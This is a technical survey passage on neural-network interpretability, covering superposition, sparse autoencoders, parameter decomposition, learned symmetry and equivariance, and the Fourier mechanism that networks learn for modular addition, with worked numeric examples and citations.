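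A lack of effect can also mislead. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, note that networks sometimes perform one task with several redundant mechanisms. Removing one may have no visible effect because another takes over. This is a problem for research on fracture, where the aim would be to find such duplicate mechanisms. Large interventions can instead produce misleading effects, because they can create activity that never occurs on real inputs and trigger computation the network doesn't normally use. Searching for the direction with the biggest effect makes this more likely.

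### More features than units

Rotation solves the two-unit problem because there are as many units as quantities. When there are more features than units, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can still store the extra features by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as one kind of distributed coding.

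The standard small example stores five features in two units, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If one feature is active at strength 1, projecting the activity onto the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves only the active feature, at strength 0.69, so the network can recover one of five features from two numbers.

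This works only if features are rarely active together. If two features that aren't neighbours are both active, each projection falls to 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.62. After the subtraction, only the inactive feature is left. Superposition saves space but causes errors like this one, so it suits features that are usually inactive.

The overlap resembles entanglement because strengthening one feature also moves the readouts of others. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) notes that superposition correlates the directions of features even when the features are independent. But when few features are active, thresholds can remove most of the interference, so one feature can change without visibly changing the rest. A superposed representation can therefore nearly pass the test for being factored, while an entangled one fails it by definition, even if it has enough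 dimensions for all its features.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is likely a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. The five-feature example points to a simpler cause, a shortage of dimensions, which could produce superposition in an otherwise orderly network. The retrained apple network has no such shortage, because it has the same architecture as the evolved network, which fits the background, body and stem into separate units.

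Mixed units don't prove superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. The units in the two-unit example are mixed even though there are only two quantities. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a popular one. It is the main reason researchers built the next tool.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly to use each direction, and its decoder adds the directions up:

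$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a "latent", a candidate feature whose direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many latents at once:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents. If the reconstruction is good, a few directions at a time can account for the activity, but we would still be assuming that the network uses those directions as parts.

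The pressure to use few latents causes two well-known errors. The first is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that splitting can continue indefinitely, even when the layer performs a single linear operation, because more specialised latents keep improving the score.

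In feature absorption, the latent for a specific feature also represents a general feature that always accompanies it. Suppose a picture of a golden retriever activates a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "retriever" direction, each at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activity of 2, while a single latent pointing between the directions reconstructs the same activity with a total of only 1.41. Penalizing total activity therefore favors using the combined latent for retrievers and keeping the "dog" latent for other dogs. The "dog" latent then looks like a general dog detector, but it doesn't activate for retrievers.

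Both errors can make a single concept look split, so a dictionary with several dog latents is weak evidence that the network has several mechanisms for dogs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which autoencoders with too few latents mix correlated features into one, which can make separate concepts look entangled.

To find out how often such errors occur, researchers have built artificial activity from features they chose themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder, including TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) tested a different training algorithm. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their data more realistic by including correlated features and hierarchies.

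| Test | True features | Dimensions | Active at once (average) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common features | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK recovered 99.9%, the other three almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, common and rare features | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK recovered 43%, the other three 7–9% |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | Nearly all recovered |
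| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | Best detection score (F1) 0.88 out of 1 |

Good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had recovered the true features. In the test with common and rare features, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Sparsity seems to help. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports full recovery only when the true features are extremely sparse, which fits the good result with three features active at a time. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, since TopK succeeded and the other types failed on the same set of equally common features.

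The F1 score of 0.88 doesn't reflect how many features the autoencoders missed. F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true occurrences it catches. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent against its best-matching feature, so features without a latent didn't lower the score. With 4,096 latents, at least three quarters of the features had none. The researchers deliberately used too few latents because they think autoencoders for real language models are also too small. Linear probes trained on the same activity scored 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The probes had labels to learn from, but their score shows that the activity contained readable information that the autoencoders missed.

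Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for the point at which nested features start to merge. None of the 200 training runs, which covered ten of 165 planned combinations of settings, recovered the full set of features or merged them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best match to a true feature typically had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for recovery. The autoencoders described the same activity differently, using about ten times as many latents at once as there were true features present. In theory, the best solution for two nested features is to merge them, so even a correct analysis of the objective may not predict what training finds.

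The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they held at or near random values. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. One baseline was only partly random, because its directions could move until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, which allows a learned component of 0.6. Even so, if nearly random dictionaries pass the usual tests, passing them isn't good evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own parts.

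Sparse autoencoders also assume that features combine by addition. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder jointly with terms for how features combine, and cut the reconstruction error by 41%. In an earlier version that added these terms after training the autoencoder, the linear terms supplied 95.5% of the correction, so an ordinary autoencoder with a larger dictionary might have achieved much of the gain.

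### Selecting weights and taking them apart

Researchers can look for parts in the weights as well as in the activity, since the weights determine what the network does with the information a layer carries. One way is to learn a mask. Researchers freeze the network, attach an adjustable on-off switch to each weight, and train the switches so that as few weights as possible perform one subtask. Csordás and colleagues used this method to find the separate adders. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) extended it to larger vision and language models, and often found subnetworks for individual subtasks that could be removed while other subtasks kept working.

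Choosing weights is a kind of training, however. In a big enough network, a search can find a working circuit among weights that were never trained on the task, so researchers should run the same search on a network with random weights as a control. Masks can also miss parts. In the two-unit example, every weight into or out of the units may contribute to both size and angle, in which case no selection of individual weights would separate the two.

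Parameter decomposition gets around this by splitting each weight into a sum. It writes a weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

where each component reads activity along the direction $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, allows no such surplus. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) gives this inability to handle superposition as a reason for a new method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). In APD, the components must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and only a few may be active on any input. Researchers have to set the number of active components in advance.

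Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced later in 2025, learns this number instead. A small extra network estimates each component's importance $g$ on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the component by a random number between $g$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. If $g$ is 0, removing any amount of the component should leave the output unchanged, however much of the other unimportant components is also removed. A separate penalty pushes the importances down. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative approach that looks for sparse directions in the loss gradients of individual examples.

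In small networks with superposition, SPD recovered directions that matched the true ones with an average cosine of 1.000 and had lengths correct to within about 1%. This was true both for five features in two dimensions and for 40 features in ten.

The results were less clear for another network, which computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split its input weights into 100 components, one per function. In the output weights, APD found about 100 parts, while SPD found a single block that worked as a whole. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the block is correct and that APD's answer came from a badly chosen number of active components, though they say they hadn't known beforehand which answer to expect. When they set SPD's importance penalty too high, SPD also split the block into roughly one piece per function. So a setting in the tool can produce a hundred apparent parts,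 even in a network small enough to study completely.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD removes unimportant components at random and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. The search guards against components that cancel each other, which could seem unimportant if they were always removed together.

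The removals also discourage feature splitting. If the method split one mechanism into many specialised copies and marked only one as important, the others would sometimes stay switched on and spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of available components eightfold, and the number the decomposition used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

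VPD also found a part that was spread across several attention heads. Transformers use these heads to move information between positions in a text, and researchers commonly study them one at a time. This model had one obvious head for attending to the previous token, but studying it alone would have missed the mechanism it shared with other heads. A single pair of components produced much of this behaviour across the heads, and removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

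VPD's components aren't fully reliable. Some seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. After a 20-step search for damaging removals, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original, where 0 means no change. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such attacks wouldn't be desirable, but this is a large failure for components that are supposed to be safe to remove. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that two decompositions of the same model from different random starts matched with average cosines of only 0.48 for writing directions and 0.51 for reading directions. A mismatch can have harmless causes, but it is hard to accept components that change from run to run as the network's own parts.

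Vigouroux and Sharkey's own version decomposes only the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else into one remainder. On the network with 100 functions, they targeted three and recovered exactly three input components. In the same four-layer language model, they then targeted CSS, the language used to style web pages. One component responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, which looks like a fractured concept of indentation. However, they had shortlisted components that were common in CSS and rare elsewhere, and their training objective also penalises components for being active on other text. Both choices make the method more likely to find a specialised part like this one, whether or not the model has a more general one.

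Vigouroux and Sharkey's best evidence comes from editing a 12-layer model that had memorised the usual Python abbreviations "np" for "numpy" and "pd" for "pandas". They took two pairs of components specific to these completions and swapped their writing directions. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. The decomposition's training had never rewarded swaps, so this success is less likely to be an artefact of the method than a good reconstruction would be. They acknowledge that this is an easy case, because each completion is a short memorised sequence.

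## Symmetry in the output and symmetry inside

Researchers use weight sweeps and sparse autoencoders to look for parts that can change separately. Symmetry needs a different test because it concerns how a network's activity on one input relates to its activity on a transformed copy of that input.

### Invariance and equivariance

A transformation group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, an inverse for each member, and the result of applying any two members in sequence. Mirror reflection gives a group with two members, leaving the input alone and flipping it. Flipping twice restores the original. Rotations form a larger group, with a member for every angle.

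Write $gx$ for the input $x$ after the transformation $g$. A function $f$ is invariant if, for every $g$ in the group and every $x$,

$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

A network that draws a symmetric butterfly is invariant under reflection, because it gives the same colour at $(x, y)$ and $(-x, y)$. A layer with activity $h$ is equivariant if

$$h(gx) = R(g)\,h(x)$$

where $R(g)$ is a matrix that depends on the transformation but not on the input. Invariance is the special case in which $R(g)$ is always the identity matrix, so the activity doesn't change at all.

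$R(g)$ has to be a fixed matrix. If it could be any function, every layer that responds differently to different inputs would pass, because one could work out the input from the activity, flip that input and compute the new activity.

### Three ways to square a number

The function $f(x) = x^2$ is invariant under the reflection that turns $x$ into $-x$. Network A computes $|x|$ and squares it, so the same unit serves both signs. Network B adds two one-sided units:

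$$u_+ = \max(x,0)^2, \qquad u_- = \max(-x,0)^2$$

Network C also uses $u_+$ for positive inputs, but it uses two units for negative ones. With $n = \max(-x,0)$, one unit computes $n^2+n$ and the other computes $n$, and the output subtracts the second from the first to get $n^2$.

All three networks give 4 at both 2 and −2. They differ in their internal activity, and in what happens when we multiply one output weight by 1.1:

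| Network | Activity at 2 | Activity at −2 | Weight changed | New output at 2 | New output at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | the only one | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| B | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | on $u_+$ | 4.4 | 4 |
| C | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 2 | on $n^2+n$ | 4 | 4.6 |

A's unit is symmetric, so changing a later weight can't break the symmetry. Neither of B's units is symmetric, but reflection swaps their activities:

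$$h(-x) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} h(x)$$

B is therefore equivariant, while C is truly fractured. C's activity for positive inputs always lies along one direction, but for negative inputs the ratio of $n^2+n$ to $n$ depends on the size of the input, so no fixed matrix can turn the first into the second. C's units also have no mirrored partners.

Both B and C can have asymmetric activation maps, and a weight sweep breaks the symmetry of the output in both, so neither result proves that a network lacks a symmetry. This slightly weakens the evidence from the retrained skull and butterfly. Their sweeps are evidence against layers made of symmetric units, but sweeping layers made of swapped pairs would also break the symmetry. A better test would be to fit one matrix $R$ to a layer's activity at every pixel and its mirror image, and measure the remaining error.

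B still isn't unified, because changing $u_+$ has no effect on negative inputs. It contains the same computation twice, like the networks that learned a separate adder for each pair of numbers. Scaling both of B's output weights together preserves the symmetry, but so does scaling all of C's, since this only rescales the output. Finding a single symmetric direction in the last hidden layer is therefore weak evidence that a network is unified.

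### Mirrored and rotated families in image networks

Large image networks contain many families of units that resemble B's pair. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes such families in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. This builds in symmetry under shifts, but not under rotations or reflections.

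Even so, InceptionV1 has a family of ten units that detect curves at different orientations. When the image rotates, activity passes from one unit to the next, so $R(g)$ is roughly a permutation of the ten units. Line detectors repeat after half a turn because a line looks the same after rotating 180 degrees. Rotated families are most common in the early layers, while mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become common in the middle layers.

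The weights follow the same pattern. One unit responds to a dog's head facing either way by combining left-facing and right-facing detectors, and the weights from one side are flipped copies of those from the other. This turns an equivariant layer into an invariant unit. Olah and colleagues compare such families to a program that repeats the same function throughout its code. A reader has to understand the function only once, but correcting one copy doesn't correct the rest.

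They found these families by looking through units, and the match was only approximate. Some families had "holes" where a transformed unit was missing. To check their judgement, they trained another network whose architecture forced half the units to come in 16 rotated copies. This network learned detectors for curves, boundaries and fur like those in InceptionV1, although its accuracy was very poor because they had not tried to tune it.

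A missing unit in a symmetric family can look like a fracture, but the network may represent the missing feature as a direction across several units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers and found curve features at orientations where no single unit responded. The paper presents selected examples, not a survey. The autoencoders also produced a doubtful feature that responded to two very different curves. This feature weakened as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, which suggests that the autoencoder had created it.

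*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, also by Gorton (2024), automates the search for families of features. A group crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the network's activity on one image to predict its activity on 32 versions of that image (16 rotations, each with and without a flip). Each feature has a separate block of numbers for each version, and comparing the blocks reveals the feature's symmetry. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, and a line feature matched itself after half a turn. The features also fell into clearer families than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the method scores the similarity of two features by their best match over all the transformations, which can also make unrelated features look more alike. A comparison with scrambled features would therefore be useful.

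Standard autoencoders may be poorly suited to this task. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a toy model whose true features differed only in orientation. As the features became more crowded, autoencoders with built-in equivariance reconstructed the activity less accurately than standard ones but recovered the features better.

### Measuring symmetry across whole networks

For transformations that come in small amounts, such as rotations, the Lie derivative measures departures from equivariance. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, turn the input by a tiny angle $t$, run the network, turn the output back and calculate how fast the result changes:

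$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \left.\frac{d}{dt}\right|_{t=0} R(g_t)^{-1} f(g_t x)$$

The value is zero if the network is equivariant. For a classifier, whose class scores shouldn't change when the image rotates, $R(g_t)$ is the identity. Mirror reflection can't be applied in small steps, so one has to compare the network's responses to the original and reflected images directly.

Gruver and colleagues measured 410 image classifiers and found that more accurate models were closer to invariant under shifts, rotations and shears. Among equally accurate models, convolutional networks were no better at handling shifts than vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and have no comparable built-in symmetry.

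They attribute much of the remaining error to aliasing. When a grid of pixels is too coarse for fine detail, the detail turns into a false, coarser pattern, and shifting the image moves this pattern by the wrong amount. Ordinary activation functions create fine detail and so cause aliasing even in convolutional networks. A filter designed to prevent aliasing reduced the error, but larger models, more data and better training methods often reduced it more. The error also grew on images unlike the training data, such as medical scans.

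The Lie derivative of a network's output can't distinguish a unified computation from a fractured one. If a network correctly computes the squared length of an arrow, the derivative under rotation is zero, however roundabout the computation. Gruver and colleagues can also divide the error among layers, but their calculation assumes that an image-shaped layer turns as a whole, like a picture. When the input image turns, activity in a family of curve detectors also shifts from some units to others, and the calculation would count this shift as error.

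*SEIS* (2026) scores each layer of a network separately for equivariance and invariance. In image classifiers, equivariance fell and invariance rose towards the deeper layers. This fits the circuits in InceptionV1 that combine families of rotated or mirrored features into invariant units. Training on transformed images raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

A large model doesn't necessarily learn a useful symmetry. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a large model that controls robots, on eight rotations of its observations and found an average equivariance error of 7.75. Building equivariance into the part that produces movements reduced the error to 0.84, and extending it to the vision part reduced the error to 0.28.

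### When a symmetry doesn't carry over to another class

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ask whether a network that has learned some objects in every pose can recognise another object in a pose missing from its training data. Their example is children, who handle their toys from every angle but see heavy furniture in only a few positions.

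They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and trained networks on all of them except the upright images of one digit, such as 5. They tried a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and repeated the test with each digit in turn. The networks did about as well on new images in familiar poses as on the training data, but much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but accuracy rose gradually when the angles were more closely spaced.

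Their explanation uses the mathematical result that, in a suitable limit, training an extremely wide network is equivalent to kernel regression. Kernel regression labels a new input by comparing it with every training example, using a similarity score called the kernel. Here the kernel depends on the architecture and doesn't change during training.

Suppose two classes have $N$ poses each, and arrange all $2N$ images in a ring so that the classes alternate. Label one class +1 and the other −1, and assume that the similarity between two images depends only on how many steps apart they are. If the training set omits one image, the error in its predicted label is

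$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}$$

Each $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the similarity matrix and corresponds to one frequency of variation around the ring. The angle brackets denote an average over all the eigenvalues. The alternating labels have the highest frequency, and their eigenvalue is $\lambda_N$. If the error is above 1, the prediction has the wrong sign.

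In an example with invented numbers, the dataset contains a 4 and a 6, each upright and upside down, and the upright 4 is left out of training. Each image has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.2 with the other image of the same digit and 0.5 with either image of the other digit. The eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, so $\varepsilon$ is about 2.5. If 4s have the label +1, the prediction for the upright 4 is −1.5, and the network classifies it as a 6. If the similarity between the two images of a digit is instead 0.6 and the similarity between different digits is 0.1, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.46 and the prediction becomes 0.54, so the network classifies the 4 correctly.

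The training set contained both poses of the 6 in each case, but that had no effect on how similar the two 4s were. Kernel regression succeeds when the classes are far enough apart, and the poses of each class close enough together, for neighbouring poses to make up for a missing one. It doesn't learn from the 6 that turning a digit preserves its identity.

Real digits don't form evenly alternating rings, so Perin and Deny averaged the digits' similarity matrices to give them the required form. They acknowledge that this step has no a priori justification, but the resulting formula tracked the exact kernel error well and roughly predicted the accuracy of an ordinary trained network. The theory guarantees success when the architecture removes the effect of the transformation. For example, a convolutional network that averages its last layer over all positions produces the same output for every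 shifted copy of an image, provided the image wraps around at the edges. The same network also did well on rotations, though the theory doesn't guarantee this.

High accuracy on rotated digits is compatible with this result. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on digits at random angles, with no pose missing for any digit, and got an error rate of 1.14%. Networks designed to handle rotation had error rates of 0.68% to 2.28%.

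Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already in their architecture. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from small images and a theory in which the kernel stays fixed. They also say that networks whose features change during training might learn symmetries in some cases. But an adaptable kernel isn't always enough. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) trained kernels that do learn features on pairs of numbers, leaving out every pair of equal numbers, which swapping leaves unchanged. Accuracy on those pairs was close to zero. Holding out more examples together with their swapped versions didn't help, but making the split asymmetric did.

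### Learning a symmetry or building it in

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, usually for every class, so it avoids the gap that Perin and Deny created. But the network may still have to handle transformations larger than any in training. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes, given as sets of points. They learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few augmented copies, and remained largely invariant well beyond the training range. Combinations of these transformations were harder, and distortions that change angles were harder still.

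The researchers also looked for the mechanisms, which differed between transformations:

- For shifts, attention concentrated on one landmark point, and the network appeared to subtract its position from the others. If every point moves by $b$, then $(x_i+b)-(x_1+b)$ is still $x_i-x_1$.
- For rotations, the attention pattern stayed nearly constant. Attention scores come from products of pairs of points, and rotation preserves the ordinary inner product of two points.
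- For changes of scale, the network relied on layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each point's activity to a fixed size.

These mechanisms look much more like network A than like a collection of special cases, since one operation handles a whole range of transformations. They also help explain why the transformers extrapolated so well. Standard transformer components already come close to performing the necessary operations, so little had to be learned in training. But the evidence for the mechanisms is mostly observational. Removing the connection that allows the subtraction prevented a reduced network from being both accurate and shift-invariant, but Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave targeted interventions on the full networks to future work.

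Chemistry provides a more demanding test, because the forces on a molecule's atoms must turn with the molecule. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much of a network's loss comes from failing to respect rotation. They rotate the input many times, undo each rotation in the output and average the results. With squared error, the loss divides exactly into the error of this average and the spread around it:

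$$L = L_{\text{mean}} + L_{\text{equiv}}$$

The altered squaring networks illustrate the two terms. The right answer is 4, and B's outputs of 4.4 and 4 average 4.2. Its loss is 0.08, of which 0.04 is error in the average and 0.04 is spread. A's outputs are both 4.4, so they have no spread, but its loss is 0.16, which shows that a perfectly symmetric network can be less accurate than an asymmetric one.

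Across three molecular tasks, the share of the loss due to asymmetry fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. It could rise again later. In a network that generates protein structures, it reached about 6% at one stage of generation after a million training steps. Shen and colleagues argue that augmentation may therefore be the better choice, since networks with built-in rotational equivariance can be 10 to 100 times slower.

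Direct comparisons are less favourable to augmentation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. With enough passes through the data, augmentation largely closed the gap between standard and equivariant transformers in how much data they needed. But the equivariant transformer did better by a similar factor at every computing budget they tested. They counted theoretical operations, and acknowledge that actual training times could differ by up to a factor of ten for the same count.

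Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, also measured training time and found that the advantage of equivariant architectures grew with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict molecular energies and forces. The loss fell roughly as $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing used, and the exponent was larger for equivariant architectures, especially those with richer geometric features.

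*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared built-in equivariance with data augmentation on small molecules, using the same architecture and settings for both. The equivariant version improved faster as the data grew, but augmentation sometimes did better when data were scarce. This contradicts the usual expectation that built-in knowledge helps most when there is little data. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that molecular researchers increasingly relax or drop built-in symmetry, and calls for more systematic comparisons.

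If asymmetry accounts for so little of the loss, building in the symmetry helps more than one would expect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also used rotated copies at test time with an unconstrained network, which should remove much of the asymmetry from its output. This lowered the loss by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged. Adding a symmetry term to the training loss didn't match the equivariant architectures either. So most of the advantage probably comes from how these architectures compute the answer, not from the answer's symmetry. They may do better because they reuse one computation for every orientation, but they also differ in the geometric features they can represent, and the experiments don't separate these two explanations.

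## Networks that learn a group operation

Symmetry is all there is to learn in modular addition, whereas in the experiments on images and molecules it was one influence among many on the right answer. Adding modulo 5 works like a clock with five hours, where 3 + 4 passes the top and lands on 2. Adding 3 turns the hand three steps from any starting hour, so each number corresponds to a rotation, and adding two numbers means performing one rotation after the other. These rotations form a group. The general task is, given any two members of a group, to name the member that results from combining them.

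The network is not told that the numbers form a cycle, like the hours on a clock. Each number has its own input unit, so the input does not mark 3 and 4 as neighbours, and the loss measures only how well the network predicts the answer. If the numbers end up arranged in a circle inside the network, that arrangement emerged during training.

### Grokking and weight decay

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several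 algorithmic tasks.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, has a large part in this. In its simplest form, it adds a term to the gradient descent update:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right)$$

Once the network fits its training data, the first term in the brackets is close to zero, but the second keeps pulling the weights down. Training then favours whichever solution gets the same answers with smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and that their networks didn't grok at all without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data the delay disappeared, and accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose together. (An auxiliary autoencoder can also speed up grokking, as a later section describes.)

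### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It uses a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies, and handles each in three steps:

1. The input weights place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where $p$ is the modulus, by supplying the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. The middle of the network multiplies the cosines and sines of the two inputs and combines the products, which adds the angles: $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and similarly for the sine.
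3. The output weights compare the total angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$, giving the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$.

With $p=5$, $k=1$, $a=3$ and $b=4$, the two numbers are at angles of 216° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The formula in step 2 gives a cosine of −0.809 for the sum, and the matching formula gives a sine of 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for the number 2, so the candidate 2 scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.309, and 0 and 4 score −0.809.

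This representation is equivariant. Adding 1 to $a$ rotates its point on the circle by the same angle whatever the value of $a$, so one rotation matrix describes the change.

Step 2 is the least obvious, because a unit adds its inputs and can't multiply them directly. But squaring a sum produces a product, since $(u+v)^2 = u^2 + 2uv + v^2$, and other curved activation functions have a similar effect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using two-layer networks that added modulo 23. They trained the networks with ReLU and then replaced it with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $x^2$ or the absolute value $|x|$, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with $x$ or $x^3$, which have no even part.

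### Why one circle isn't enough

With a single frequency, the right answer wins only narrowly when $p$ is large. For $p=113$, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1, so the network would need very large weights to separate them. Other frequencies place different wrong answers close to the right one, and adding their scores widens the gap. The example with $p=5$ has only two distinct frequencies, and together they give every wrong answer the same low score:

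| Candidate $c$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59.

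Using several frequencies also helps two-layer networks because a single neuron's signal is weak for some pairs of inputs. He and colleagues show that the signal is multiplied by $\cos^2(\pi k(a-b)/p)$, which nearly vanishes for those pairs, while a neuron with another frequency can still give a strong signal. Each neuron also adds errors, which cancel when the network sums the outputs of many neurons with different starting angles. Even in the ideal case, though, the network gives extra support to $2a$ and $2b$, half as much as it gives to $a+b$. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, these false peaks fall on 1 and 3. The right answer still scores highest, and for a fixed number of neurons its lead was largest when the network used every frequency.

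There is unusually good evidence that the transformer works this way. Of its 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply, and when they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%. The network therefore represents the frequencies separately, mostly in different groups of neurons.

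### Matrices or cosets

Addition is an easy case because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. A permutation rearranges a row of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying two of them in the opposite order usually gives a different result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the circle mechanism to such groups using representations in the mathematical sense, which differs from the sense used so far. Such a representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every member $a$ of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining members, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. It is irreducible if the space the matrices act on contains no smaller nonzero space that they all preserve. For modular addition, each frequency gives one such representation, made of 2-by-2 rotation matrices. The group of permutations of five items has seven irreducible representations,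 including a "sign" that marks each permutation as even or odd and a "standard" one made of 4-by-4 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them and scores each candidate by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c=ab$. For rotations, the formula becomes $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, twice the score in the circle mechanism.

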